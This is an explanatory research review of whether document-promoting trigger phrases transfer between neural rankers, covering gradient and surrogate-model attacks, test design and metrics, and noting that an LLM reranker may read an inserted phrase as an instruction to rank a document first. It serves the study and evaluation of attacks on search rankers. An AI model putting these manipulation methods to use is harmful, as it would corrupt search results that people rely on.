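# Do document-promoting trigger phrases transfer between neural rankers?

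## Trigger phrases and the rankers they are tested on

A trigger phrase is a short string that raises a document's position in search results when someone adds it to the document. These search systems sort documents using neural rankers, which are language models that score each document's relevance to a query. Researchers usually find a trigger using one ranker whose internals they can inspect. The trigger transfers if it also works on other rankers.

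In an invented example, someone searches for "how long does a passport renewal take". The system collects 1,000 candidate passages, and a passage about seasoning a cast-iron pan ranks 997th, included because it contains the words "long" and "take". Someone then adds a five-word trigger, unrelated to pans or passports, to the start of that passage. monoBERT, a ranker built on the language model BERT, now ranks it 38th, while monoT5, built on a different language model called T5, ranks it 981st. The trigger transferred in the weak sense that the passage rose on both rankers, but a rise of 16 places on monoT5 is too small to be useful.

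The numbers are made up, though the starting point is realistic. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) report that their triggers raised nearly 98% of passages originally ranked 995 to 1,000 and brought nearly 40% into the top 100.

### From a collection to a ranked list

Search systems rarely run a neural ranker over their whole collection because it takes too much computation. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) points out that running BERT on a million texts for every query is impractical. The usual design, called retrieve-then-rerank, has two stages. A fast method, most often the word-matching formula BM25, pulls perhaps a thousand candidates from the collection, and a slower, better model scores and reorders them. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) still recommends BM25 for the first stage when the collection is large, with the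 neural model ColBERT as the reranker.

The second stage earns its cost. When Nogueira and Cho (2019), in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, reordered BM25's top 1,000 passages with the model that others now call monoBERT, mean reciprocal rank went from 16.7 to 36.5 out of 100. (For each query, take one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or zero if the top ten holds none; then average.)

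But a reranker can only reorder the passages that the first stage retrieves. BM25 returns only passages that share at least one word with the query, as *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) notes, and in one setup in the 2020 survey, its top 1,000 held about 86% of the relevant passages. The five trigger words on the pan passage do not occur in the query, so they add nothing to its BM25 score, and the extra length lowers that score slightly. Since the passage is at rank 997, this may be enough to push it out of the top 1,000, in which case monoBERT never scores it.

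Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, distinguish first-stage attacks, meant to get a document onto the candidate list, from reranker attacks, which start with a document already on it. A rank gain measured only on the reranker supports claims only about that stage.

### Where an added word enters the score

BERT turns each token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence into a vector that depends on all the tokens around it. monoBERT puts a special marker, the query and the passage into a single sequence and uses only the marker's vector. One linear layer turns that vector into two numbers, for "relevant" and "not relevant", and a softmax converts them into the probability that the passage is relevant. Rankers that process the query and document together like this are called cross-encoders.

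An added word can change a BERT ranker's score by influencing the vectors of the other tokens, including the query's, in successive layers. A word added at the start of a passage also shifts the position of every later token, and it can push the end of a long document out of the input, since BERT takes at most 512 tokens. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Qiao and colleagues deleted tokens from documents and compared a BERT ranker's scores before and after. Only a few tokens in each document affected the score much, and these were often words that also appeared in the query.

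monoT5 is a cross-encoder too, with a different way of producing the number. T5 takes text in and generates text out. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2020), in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, gave it a prompt with the labels "Query:", "Document:" and "Relevant:", and trained it to answer "true" or "false". If $z_t$ and $z_f$ are the model's raw scores for those two words, the relevance score is

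$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{e^{z_t} + e^{z_f}}$$

The score depends only on the difference between $z_t$ and $z_f$, so a trigger gains as much by lowering the logit for "false" as by raising the one for "true". The added word again interacts with everything else in the input. Two differences from monoBERT could each prevent a trigger from transferring. T5 uses a different tokenizer, so it may split a string that was tuned token by token on BERT into different tokens. BERT also adds a vector to every token that marks it as query or document, while monoT5 separates the two only by the labels in its prompt.

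A dense bi-encoder never puts query and document in the same input. The version by Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, has one BERT network for questions and another for passages. Each compresses its text into a single vector of 768 numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two:

$$s(q,p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p)$$

The system computes the passage vectors in advance, which makes this design fast enough to replace BM25 in the first stage. It also means that a trigger does all its work before any query arrives. Write $p'$ for the passage with the trigger added, and the gain in score is

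$$E_Q(q) \cdot \big(E_P(p') - E_P(p)\big)$$

The trigger shifts the passage's vector by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, so the passage's score for each query rises or falls depending on how that query's vector lies relative to the shift. In monoBERT, the same added word can have quite different effects with different queries because the network processes the word and the query together.

Late-interaction models sit between these designs. ColBERT, from Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, encodes query and document separately but keeps one vector per token. For each query token it finds the most similar document token, and it adds up these best matches:

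$$s(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

The successor model in *ColBERTv2* (2021) keeps the same rule. Each similarity is a cosine and cannot exceed 1, so an added word directly raises the score only if it matches some query token better than anything already in the document, and the gain for that token is at most the gap between the previous best match and 1. The pan passage matches "passport" and "renewal" badly, so added words could raise its score a lot.

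An added word can also affect ColBERT's score in two less obvious ways. ColBERT pads short queries to a fixed length with blank tokens and includes them in the sum, so the word can add to the score by matching those tokens. The word also changes the vectors of nearby words in the document. Even a comma could therefore change the score, although ColBERT discards the comma's own vector.

An LLM reranker is a general-purpose generative model that receives its task in a prompt. The prompt may ask it to judge one document, choose the better of two, or rank a whole list. When it judges one document at a time, the score can come from the probability of an answer word, much as in monoT5. When it compares several, it may generate only an ordering, without scores, and a document's position then depends partly on which others are in the prompt. A trigger phrase added to a document becomes part of the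 prompt, where it can act as a relevance cue or as an instruction to rank that document first. monoBERT would process such an instruction only as additional text.

BM25 is the simplest of the rankers. It sums a contribution from each query word that the document contains, giving more weight to rare words and discounting long documents. Adding a word to a document therefore raises its score if the word is in the query, and otherwise lowers it slightly by making the document longer.

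### The collections behind most of the tests

Most published tests use MS MARCO, a collection Microsoft released in 2016 with questions from Bing's query logs. The passage version holds 8.8 million extracts from web pages, averaging about 56 words each. It has about 500,000 training queries and 6,980 development queries, and human annotators marked roughly one passage per query as relevant.

The Deep Learning tracks of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, use the same passages but far fewer queries, each with many more labels. Assessors judged 43 queries in 2019 and 54 in 2020, with over 200 passages per query. According to the 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues, researchers commonly train the ranker on MS MARCO and attack it on the 43 queries from 2019.

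These collections affect what a trigger test can find. Five added words make up about a twelfth of an average MS MARCO passage, but less than half a percent of an average text in the document version of the collection, where the mean length is over 1,100 words. Relevance labels also matter. Counting the places a passage gained doesn't require them, but claiming that an *irrelevant* passage rose does, and an unlabelled passage in MS MARCO may simply be one that no annotator looked at. This is a minor concern for a passage at rank 997 but a real one for a passage at rank 60.

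Neural rankers are usually trained first on MS MARCO, even when they are meant for other fields, so the source ranker (used to find the trigger) and the target ranker (on which the trigger is then tested) have often learnt from the same examples. When a trigger transfers between two such rankers, their shared training data is as plausible an explanation as any similarity in design.

### One query or many

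A query-specific trigger is fitted to one query, and often to one document. A universal trigger is a single string meant to work for many queries and documents. In *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022) made both kinds for the same type of BERT ranker, calling them "local" and "global" triggers.

Query-specific and universal triggers were both found by gradient-guided word search. The search computes the gradient of the ranker's score with respect to an added word's vector, which gives the direction that raises the score fastest. It uses this direction to pick promising replacements from the whole vocabulary, and repeats until the score stops improving. The search uses the score of one query-document pair for a query-specific trigger and the average score over a set of queries for a universal trigger.

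On short passages, three well-chosen words at the start lifted a passage, on average, from below rank 50 into the top three of a list of 100. Universal triggers were less effective than query-specific ones, as one would expect, since the same string has to work for every query. Rank shifts were smaller on ClueWeb09, a collection of full web pages, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to document length.

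The trigger words are better evidence about transfer than the gains are. About half of the words that the query-specific search chose for promotion came from the query. Such words should help on nearly any ranker, including BM25, because rankers reward matches with the query. A query-specific trigger can therefore transfer largely through keyword stuffing.

A universal trigger has no single query to copy from. Wang and colleagues' universal trigger for promotion included "earthquakes", "tornadoes" and "childbirth". They found that the recurring promotion words were neither common in the collection nor closely tied to its relevance labels, and they left the cause open. The effect might well carry over to related models if it comes from BERT's pretraining or from the training data, but there is no obvious reason it would if it is a quirk of one trained model. Transfer results for one kind of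 trigger are therefore weak evidence about the other kind.

### With and without the weights

The gradient search needs the ranker's weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this white-box access, and outsiders seldom have it. Khattab and Zaharia mention that Google and Bing both adapted BERT-based rankers as proprietary systems, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters of a real-life ranker are hard to get. A trigger found with white-box access therefore matters outside the laboratory only if it also works on rankers whose weights are hidden.

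An outsider who can query the target can also train a surrogate, a model that imitates it. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu and colleagues sent queries to the target and recorded the ranked lists. From each list they drew pairs of passages, treated the higher-ranked one as the better answer, and trained their own BERT model to reproduce those preferences. They needed neither the target's scores nor human relevance labels. On average, the surrogate's top ten shared 77.2% of its passages with the target's. Since they had the surrogate's weights, they ran a gradient-based search for triggers on it, then tested those triggers on the target.

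Those triggers only had to transfer between similar models. Liu and colleagues chose BERT-base and the smaller MiniLM as representative targets, both used as cross-encoders, and the surrogate was a BERT cross-encoder trained to agree with its target. They also allowed that the attacker might hold a small part of the target's training data. The triggers were query-specific, and each was tailored to its passage. Their headline result of 98% is good evidence for transfer under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that a string found on a public monoBERT will change any document's rank on a dense bi-encoder that the attacker has never queried.

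A published trigger for monoBERT threatens a search system only if it also works on the ranker that system uses. Operators who deploy a downloaded ranker unchanged are more exposed, because anyone can download the same model and search directly for triggers that work on it, without relying on transfer.

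## Setting up a transfer test and reading its numbers

A transfer test measures the same documents with and without the trigger, first on the source ranker and then on each target. It has four steps:

1. Confirm that the trigger works on the source ranker, using queries that played no part in the search for it.
2. Fix the exact string and its place in the document.
3. Add the string to the same documents for every target, and record each document's rank before and after.
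4. Repeat the measurement with control strings: random words of equal length, and the query itself.

### Confirming the trigger on its source

The universal trigger in *BERT Rankers are Brittle* is a useful example of a source result. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard BERT models, once on ClueWeb09 and once on MS MARCO passages. To promote documents, their search looks for the string $x$ that makes the ranker's average score as high as possible:

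$$\arg\max_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,d)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\Phi(q,\, d\odot x)\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the ranker's relevance score, $d\odot x$ is document $d$ with the string added, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of query-document pairs. (The paper prints the version for demotion, which minimises the same average.)

The experiment used 200 queries for ClueWeb09 and, for MS MARCO, 1,000 development queries plus 200 from the TREC Deep Learning test set. Each query had a list of 100 documents. Ten were drawn from the bottom half to promote and ten from the top half to demote, and the added words went at the start of each document. The results are average shifts in rank, as a fraction of the distance the document could have moved, so a promotion score of 1 means every document chosen for promotion reached the top.

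| Collection | Words added | Promotion, universal | Promotion, query-specific | Demotion, universal | Demotion, query-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb09 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| MS MARCO passages | 3 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

For promotion, the universal trigger trailed the query-specific ones by 18 points on ClueWeb09 and by 8 on the shorter MS MARCO passages.

The universal figures probably overstate the trigger's effect somewhat. The search updated the trigger on the whole query set until the average score stopped improving, and the paper describes no separate test queries. A trigger tuned on 200 queries can pick up their topics. The published promotion trigger, apparently the one for ClueWeb09, is "hinduism earthquakes childbirth tornadoes Wikipedia". Among the 200 ClueWeb09 queries, Wang and colleagues counted 8 about nature, 14 about ethnicity and around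 24 about diseases, and they thought such queries helped produce the topical words. Some of the 0.63 may therefore come from ordinary topical matching on those queries. Testing the trigger on held-out queries about other subjects would show how much.

The fix is to split the queries before the search starts, find the trigger on one part, and report the source gain on the other. A query-specific trigger is made for a single query, so there are no others to hold out. The source check for such a trigger is to add the finished string to its document and rerank. If the claim covers more than one document, the check should also include documents that weren't used in the search.

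The explainability survey by Anand and colleagues, which all three of the original paper's authors co-wrote, lists the same five words as promoting documents. But it gives their average effect as 63 ranks, and the average fall caused by a different, demoting trigger as 84 ranks. These look like the fractions 0.63 and 0.84 from the table, misread as ranks. A document drawn at random from the top half of a list of 100 can fall at most 74.5 ranks on average, so an average fall of 84 can't be right. By the same arithmetic, the promotion effect is roughly 47 ranks.

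None of this is evidence of transfer. Wang and colleagues tested only the BERT-base architecture and left more varied models for future work. They adapted their universal search from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, triggers optimised on one model also worked on others in every task considered, but the tasks didn't include ranking.

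### Freezing the string and its place

Freezing the trigger as text is safest because gradient search works with a model's own tokens, and some of them change when someone writes them into a document. The demotion trigger in the survey is "acceptable competition rayon favour ##kei", where the hash marks mean that "kei" continues a word. If someone types this into a web page, BERT's tokenizer will treat the marks as ordinary symbols and split the text differently. The source gain to report is therefore the one measured on the typed text.

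The trigger's position has to stay fixed too. On ClueWeb09, Wang and colleagues tried the start, the middle, the end, random places, and the places where the original words had the highest or lowest gradients. Changes at the start moved documents much further in the ranking than changes anywhere else. They suspect that BERT rankers associate the opening words more strongly with relevance, but left that question for later work. If the trigger is at the start of documents for the source ranker and at the end for the target, a small gain on the target could come from the position, the ranker or both.

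The number of words in a trigger also matters. In the same experiments, one added word moved ClueWeb09 documents almost half the possible distance and seven moved them more than 90% of it, with noticeably smaller gains after the fifth word. A trigger shortened to fit a target therefore needs its own measurement on the source ranker.

A string at the end of a long document may fall beyond BERT's 512-token limit. Some systems set a lower limit. *Order-Disorder*, for example, allowed 256 tokens for the query and passage together. It is worth checking that the trigger is still in the target's input before recording a failure to transfer.

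The edited document should also replace the original in the list, because the two will tie if the edit doesn't change the score. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) ran into this with BM25 in *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, while testing hand-picked universal triggers, mostly words from monoT5's prompt. BM25 ignored the added word "information" because it was on the stopword list, so the edited document scored the same as the original. The tie-break then produced a small rank change with a success rate of 0%.

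### Random words and the query as controls

Adding any five words to a document lengthens it and shifts the rest of the text. MacAvaney and colleagues found, in work that Anand and colleagues summarise, that neural rankers can score a document higher when irrelevant text is added. The random-word control measures how much of the trigger's gain comes from adding text of any kind.

Wang and colleagues included such a control, with the same number of randomly chosen tokens, and their triggers clearly beat it. But they plotted the control's result without reporting the number, so readers can't subtract it from the gains in the table.

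One control string isn't enough, because it may turn out to be a trigger itself. Parry and colleagues matched their controls to the prompt words by token count. On the smallest monoT5 model, five copies of "relevant:" at the start of a passage raised it by 12.8 places on average over the 2019 TREC queries, while five copies of "information:", intended as a control, raised it by 111.7. Compared with that control alone, "relevant:" would look worse than random text, which may not be true, but without any control its 12.8 places would look like the effect of a prompt word. A few dozen random strings give a range to compare the trigger with. Tokenizers differ, so strings that match in length on the source model may not match on the target, and the token counts therefore belong in the write-up.

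Inserting the query is a different kind of control. Most rankers score a passage higher when it contains the query, so this control shows how much an attacker can gain without using a model. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu and colleagues put the query in front of passages from the bottom of a list of 1,000. Every passage rose, by about 950 places on average, and about 90% reached the top 100 on both target rankers. Their strongest query-specific triggers moved between 33% and 40% of passages into the top 100. An attacker might still prefer a trigger because a pasted query is easier to spot. At one threshold, a spam detector flagged 80% of the sampled passages with pasted queries and 14% of those with the paper's more natural-sounding triggers.

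With a query-specific trigger, it also helps to delete any query words and test the rest of the string. If the remaining words don't raise the document's rank on the target ranker, the transfer came from keyword stuffing.

### What the measures count

Write $r$ for a document's rank before the edit and $r'$ for its rank afterwards, with 1 at the top, and let $P$ be the set of query-document pairs in the test. Parry and colleagues define two measures. The success rate is the share of pairs in which the document rose:

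$$\text{SR} = \frac{\left|\{(q,d)\in P : r' < r\}\right|}{|P|}$$

The mean rank change is the average number of places gained, with losses counted as negative:

$$\text{MRC} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(q,d)\in P} (r - r')$$

Neither measure shows whether anyone would see the document. The share reaching the top $k$ addresses this by counting the pairs with $r' \le k$, excluding documents already in the top $k$. It can be far lower than the success rate. *Led to Mislead* (2026) tested injected text on a DistilRoBERTa ranker. In the harder of its two document groups, the text raised nearly every document, by 711.6 places on average for the best version, but only 23.5% reached the top 10 and 59.9% the top 50.

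The transfer ratio compares the two rankers directly:

$$T = \frac{\text{MRC}_{\text{target}}}{\text{MRC}_{\text{source}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the trigger raised documents by as many places on the target as on the source. If the trigger raised documents on the source, a negative ratio means that it lowered them on the target. The ratio is unstable when the source gain is small. It is also misleading when documents start at very different ranks on the two rankers, since a document at rank 30 can't gain 700 places.

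Wang and colleagues divide each change in rank by the number of places the document could move, which helps with that. Their printed formula needs two corrections before reuse for promotion. It divides by the number of places below the document, so a rise from rank 90 to rank 10 in a list of 100 would score 80/10, or 8. It also takes the absolute value of the change, which would count a fall as a success. For promotion, the fraction should be $(r - r')/(r - 1)$, with its sign kept, where $r$ is the original rank and $r'$ is the new one.

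### A worked example

Suppose ten documents all rank 900th on both rankers. On the source, the trigger lifts each by 700 places, to rank 200. On the target, it lifts nine by 20 places and drops the tenth by 80.

The success rate on the target is 90%, but the transfer is weak. The mean rank change is (9 × 20 − 80)/10 = 10 places, and the transfer ratio is 10/700, or 1.4%. None of the ten documents gets near the first page. If random words of the same length gain 8 places on the target, the trigger itself adds only 2.

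The mean gain of 10 places is uncertain because its standard error is also 10, the result of one large loss among only ten documents. A larger sample would show whether the gain is real, but a statistically significant gain can still be too small to matter. Parry and colleagues found that adding "true" to passages produced a statistically significant gain on the smallest monoT5, but the average gain was only 1.0 place and the success rate was 46%.

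The pattern in the example also occurs in published results. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu and colleagues ran a baseline attack, the gradient-guided word search HotFlip, on a surrogate that imitated a MiniLM ranker. Its query-specific triggers raised 69.2% of passages on the surrogate, by an average of 150.9 places. On MiniLM itself, they raised 75.2% of passages, but by an average of only 12.0 places. The success rate was higher on the target than on the surrogate, yet the transfer ratio is 8%. None of the passages reached the top 100.

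### Choices that inflate the result

Picking the best position or number of repetitions separately for each target biases a test towards finding transfer. The mistake is easy to make because it seems to give the trigger a fair chance. Suppose a tester tries one to five copies of a string at the start, at the end and at random places, which makes 15 settings. If the string does nothing and each setting's mean gain has a standard error of 5 places, the best of 15 independent results will still show an average gain of almost 9 places. Real settings are correlated, so the bias is smaller. Parry and colleagues report the strongest setting for each model, so their comparison between architectures should be read with this bias in mind. An attacker who can query the target might tune the settings this way, but the trigger is then adapted to the target. A transfer test should take its settings from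 the source, or report all of them for every target.

Starting ranks can also mislead. Liu and colleagues tested the five lowest-ranked passages out of 1,000 for each query. A passage at rank 998 has 997 places above it and two below, so almost any change in its rank will be a rise. This may be why the HotFlip triggers had such a high success rate on MiniLM but so small a gain. Large gains from the bottom also don't imply gains near the top. When Parry and colleagues added five copies of "relevant" to passages, those in monoT5's top 200 moved much less, in either direction, than those between ranks 500 and 700.

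Someone who wants to move a page from rank 30 into the top five learns little from a test on a document at rank 998. It is therefore better to sample documents from several bands, such as ranks 11 to 50, 51 to 200 and 201 to 1,000, and report each band separately. The documents should stay the same for every target, even though their starting ranks will differ.

The last error is to rerank a fixed list when the real system searches the whole corpus. Most of the tests above rerank fixed lists. Wang and colleagues used lists of 100, and Parry and colleagues used BM25's top 1,000. This is a fair way to test a reranker, provided the edited document would still make the list, but a poor way to test a dense bi-encoder that does the first-stage search itself. Suppose the bi-encoder ranks a passage 300th among BM25's 1,000 candidates, and the trigger lifts it to 40th. In a search over all 8.8 million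 MS MARCO passages, thousands that BM25 never retrieved may score higher than that passage, leaving it too far down the results for the person searching to see.

A fixed candidate list can also hide a real effect. A universal trigger might bring a passage into the results for queries where it was never a candidate, and a test that only reranks existing candidates can't detect that. To support a claim about a whole search system, the tester has to index the edited document and run every stage. If the document drops out of the candidate list, the tester should count that as a loss, for example by assigning it rank 1,001 in a system that keeps 1,000 candidates. Leaving it out of the average would remove the cases in which the trigger lowered the document's rank the most.

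## Testing BERT-style cross-encoders

In *Order-Disorder*, Liu and colleagues measured the same triggers on the source ranker and on the target, so their results show how much of each gain survives the move. They attacked two cross-encoders, BERT-Large and the smaller MiniLM. (The paper's threat model names BERT-base as a target, but its attack experiments used BERT-Large.)

### Matched and crossed surrogates

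Liu and colleagues built a separate surrogate for each target. They first trained BERT-base on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with Wikipedia passages, so that it could estimate relevance in general. They then trained it to imitate the target, using about 400 pairs of passages from the target's ranked list for each MS MARCO development query.

Liu and colleagues used each surrogate to search for a six-word trigger for every query-passage pair. The test covered 100 queries from the 2019 TREC track and, for each query, the five passages that the target ranked lowest out of 1,000, for a total of 500 passages per target. They put the trigger at the front of each passage. In the crossed tests, they tried triggers found with one target's surrogate on the other target.

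| Surrogate imitates | Target | Top-ten overlap with target | Passages reaching top 100 | Mean gain in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 71.3% | 21.6% | 417.3 |
| MiniLM | MiniLM | 77.0% | 15.2% | 373.4 |
| MiniLM | BERT-Large | 68.6% | 19.4% | 316.2 |
| BERT-Large | MiniLM | 68.4% | 6.0% | 268.5 |

On MiniLM, the matched surrogate clearly helped: 15.2% of passages reached the top 100, against 6.0% with the crossed one. On BERT-Large, the gap between 21.6% and 19.4% is 11 passages out of 500, which could easily be chance, although the mean gain fell by about 100 places.

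The overlap column predicts these results poorly. Both crossed surrogates shared about 68.5% of their top ten with the target, yet one got three times as many passages into the top 100 as the other, and the surrogate with the highest overlap wasn't the most successful. BERT-Large seems to be the easier target whatever the source. Agreement on the ten best passages also may not indicate much about how two rankers score a passage at rank 998.

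The paper reports that two BERT rankers trained identically except for the random seed shared 75.3% of their top ten, about the same agreement as between MiniLM and its surrogate. But the paper's description of its settings implies that the 75.3% instead compares BERT-Large with a BERT ranker trained on MS MARCO labels. If so, training on labels produced a closer match to BERT-Large than training a surrogate to imitate it did.

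The best evidence that imitation helps comes from an experiment that kept the search method and changed only the source ranker. Liu and colleagues ran their search on a BERT ranker that had learnt from MS MARCO's labels and had never seen MiniLM's output. Its triggers brought 2.4% of passages into MiniLM's top 50, compared with 10.2% for the matched surrogate and 3.8% for the crossed one. The cutoff may be the top 100, since the text mislabels some other top-100 figures as top 50. In that case, the 2.4% should be compared with 15.2% and 6.0%. With either cutoff, imitating MiniLM helped far more than imitating a different ranker.

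### What other search methods lose

The paper also tested two older kinds of trigger. Song, Rush and Shmatikov introduced the first, semantic collisions, in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020). These are short texts that a model scores as relevant to a query even though they are unrelated to it in meaning. The aggressive version uses whatever tokens raise the score most. The regularised version adds a penalty for improbable text, and the natural version uses a language model to choose words that read like ordinary English. Liu and colleagues generated all three on a BERT ranker trained on MS MARCO, without imitation.

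The second kind comes from HotFlip, the plain gradient-guided word search. Liu and colleagues ran it on the same surrogates as their own method, PAT. All the triggers in the table below are query-specific, and HotFlip and PAT use a matched surrogate for each target.

| Method | Gain on source | Gain on BERT-Large | Gain on MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive collisions | 658.2 | 116.5 | 39.7 |
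| Regularised collisions | 634.1 | 58.6 | 31.0 |
| Natural collisions | 608.3 | 298.0 | 154.0 |
| HotFlip | 173.3 (BERT-Large's surrogate), 150.9 (MiniLM's) | 42.6 | 12.0 |
| PAT | 471.5, 485.7 | 417.3 | 373.4 |
| PAT without fluency or consistency constraints | 605.6, 651.1 | 585.4 | 557.1 |

Aggressive collisions had the largest gain on their source ranker but kept only 18% of it on BERT-Large and 6% on MiniLM, so choosing a method by source results alone would have led to the wrong choice. Natural collisions had a slightly smaller gain on the source and kept 49% and 25% of it, while PAT kept 89% and 77%.

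HotFlip had a high success rate but small gains on BERT-Large, as it did on MiniLM. Its triggers raised 87.4% of passages on BERT-Large, compared with 68.8% on the surrogate, but only one passage in 500 reached the top 100.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the collisions' losses that transfer needs an imitation model, but the collisions differ from PAT in both source and search method. HotFlip used the imitation models and still lost at least three quarters of its gain, so imitation isn't enough by itself. HotFlip triggers made for MiniLM did better on BERT-Large (39.1 places) than on MiniLM (12.0).

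### Why fluency seems to help collisions and hurt PAT

A search that can use any tokens can find odd strings that exploit quirks of one trained model. Restricting it to plausible English rules out many of those strings, and the rest are more likely to affect another model that has learnt from the same language. This would explain why natural collisions transfer best, but not why regularised collisions, which also had a penalty for improbable text, transferred worse than aggressive ones. It may matter more for transfer that natural collisions are built from a language model's suggestions than that they are fluent.

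PAT has a different problem. Its search favours triggers with a high relevance score on the surrogate, fluent wording, and a plausible fit with the passage. Because the passage is irrelevant to the query, a trigger that fits the passage will tend to fit the query less well. PAT also favours words related to the query and words from the top-ranked passages, which should help on almost any ranker. Dropping the constraints on fluency and fit with the passage lets the search use more of those words.

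The results for the separate constraints fit this account reasonably well. On MiniLM, removing the fluency term raised the share of passages in the top 100 from 15.2% to 20.4%, removing the consistency term raised it to 29.4%, and removing both raised it to 33.4%. On BERT-Large, the two terms had about equal effects, and removing both raised the share from 21.6% to 40.0%.

One of the paper's examples shows how the constraints change the trigger's wording. For the query "what type of eruption does pavolf have", a passage about the French and Indian War originally ranked 998th. The full method's trigger, "is known as torvolf", raised it to rank 65. Without the fluency term, the trigger became "type known as torvolf" and the passage reached rank 6. The second trigger contains the query word "type", and both end with a fragment of "pavolf". This looks a lot like partial keyword stuffing, though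 the paper reports no test with the query words removed.

The triggers that transferred best were also the easiest to notice. Three annotators judged 50 passages for each version and rated 70% of those with full PAT triggers as normal, compared with 12% of those with unconstrained triggers and 10% of those with pasted queries.

Removing the constraints also changed the best position. On MiniLM, unconstrained triggers moved 33.4% of passages into the top 100 when placed at the front and 24.0% when placed at the end. Full PAT triggers did about as well at the end (17.2%) as at the front (15.2%), so the usual advice to put a trigger first doesn't hold for every kind.

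### Three figures to handle with care

For triggers from MiniLM's surrogate, the reported success rate on BERT-Large is 47.2% and the mean gain is 316.2 places. These figures are compatible because a passage at rank 998 can fall by only two places. The passages that didn't rise would barely lower the mean, so the others would need to gain about 670 places on average. Given the reported shares in the top 20, 50, 100 and 500, the overall mean could be anywhere from about 265 to 394.

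The reported success rate is still hard to believe. It would mean that more than half of the passages failed to rise at all, even though nearly a fifth reached the top 100. The other three surrogate-target pairs had success rates between 92% and 94%, and even HotFlip triggers from the same surrogate raised 88.4% of passages on BERT-Large. The most likely explanation is a misprinted digit, and a value such as 97.2% would fit. The 66.2% reported for PAT without its fluency term on BERT-Large may also be a misprint. For these rows, the mean gain and the share in the top 100 are safer to cite.

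The second discrepancy is in the share of passages that PAT moved into MiniLM's top 100, which is 20.4% in the paper's text but 15.2% in its results. The correct figure for full PAT is 15.2%. The 20.4% is for the version without the fluency term, and the separate experiment on trigger position lists the same figure for each version.

The paper's headline figures, nearly 98% of passages raised and nearly 40% in the top 100, also need caution because they match the results for the versions with constraints removed. The two figures come from different rows of the transfer results. The 40.0% is for BERT-Large, where 95.6% of passages rose, and the rates near 98% are for MiniLM, where at most 33.4% reached the top 100.

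### ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa

In *EMPRA*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test of whether a surrogate helps only against the ranker it imitates or also against similar rankers. They trained a BERT-base surrogate on MiniLM's ranked lists for 6,837 MS MARCO queries and tested it on three cross-encoders: MiniLM, ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa. For comparison, they used a BERT-base ranker trained on Natural Questions without access to any of the targets. The test covered 1,000 queries, each with five passages from ranks 51 to 100 and five from ranks 996 to 1,000.

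The study's own method, EMPRA, inserts a generated sentence instead of a short trigger. It moves a sentence from the document towards the query's meaning, turns the result back into text, and uses a ranker to choose the best candidate and position. The study also reran PAT and the gradient search from *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, adding up to 12 words at the start of the passage in both cases. All three methods tailor the added text to a particular query and document. The table gives the share of the bottom-ranked passages that reached the top 50.

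| Method | Source | MiniLM | ELECTRA | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | Surrogate of MiniLM | 20.1% | 18.0% | 18.1% |
| PAT | Natural Questions ranker | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Gradient search | Surrogate of MiniLM | 85.9% | 88.0% | 78.4% |
| Gradient search | Natural Questions ranker | 47.6% | 47.3% | 39.6% |
| EMPRA | Surrogate of MiniLM | 87.0% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| EMPRA | Natural Questions ranker | 64.2% | 60.0% | 58.7% |

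The surrogate helped a lot, and almost as much against ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa as against MiniLM, the only ranker it had imitated. So the benefit here can't come mainly from copying MiniLM's peculiarities.

Familiarity with MS MARCO is one possible explanation. All three targets were trained on that collection, and the surrogate was trained on its queries and passages. The Natural Questions ranker performed poorly on MS MARCO, with a mean reciprocal rank of 21.0 out of 100, barely above BM25's 18.4, while the surrogate scored 37.0. But this explanation doesn't fit well with *Order-Disorder*, where a ranker trained directly on MS MARCO labels was a poor source, as was a surrogate of the wrong target. Another possible explanation is that MiniLM and the ELECTRA ranker may be unusually alike, since they come from the same published family of MS MARCO cross-encoders. Separating these explanations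 would require running the same search method on both a surrogate and a ranker trained on MS MARCO labels, then testing the triggers on several unrelated targets.

The number of queries used to train a surrogate also matters. When Bigdeli and colleagues trained one on only 200 queries, EMPRA brought 47.5% of the bottom-ranked passages into MiniLM's top ten, compared with 64.9% for the full surrogate. A different public model, also trained on Natural Questions, achieved 47.6% without any queries to the target, so the small surrogate had no advantage over a well-chosen public model.

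The choice of public model mattered too. The BERT ranker in the table scored 35.1% on this measure, the lowest of the four public models in the study, although it was the best of them at ordinary retrieval. Comparisons based on it therefore overstate how much an attacker gains from imitation. The paper's headline result, that almost 96% of passages from ranks 51 to 100 reached the top ten, also depends on the full surrogate. With the Natural Questions BERT ranker as the source, 74.3% did.

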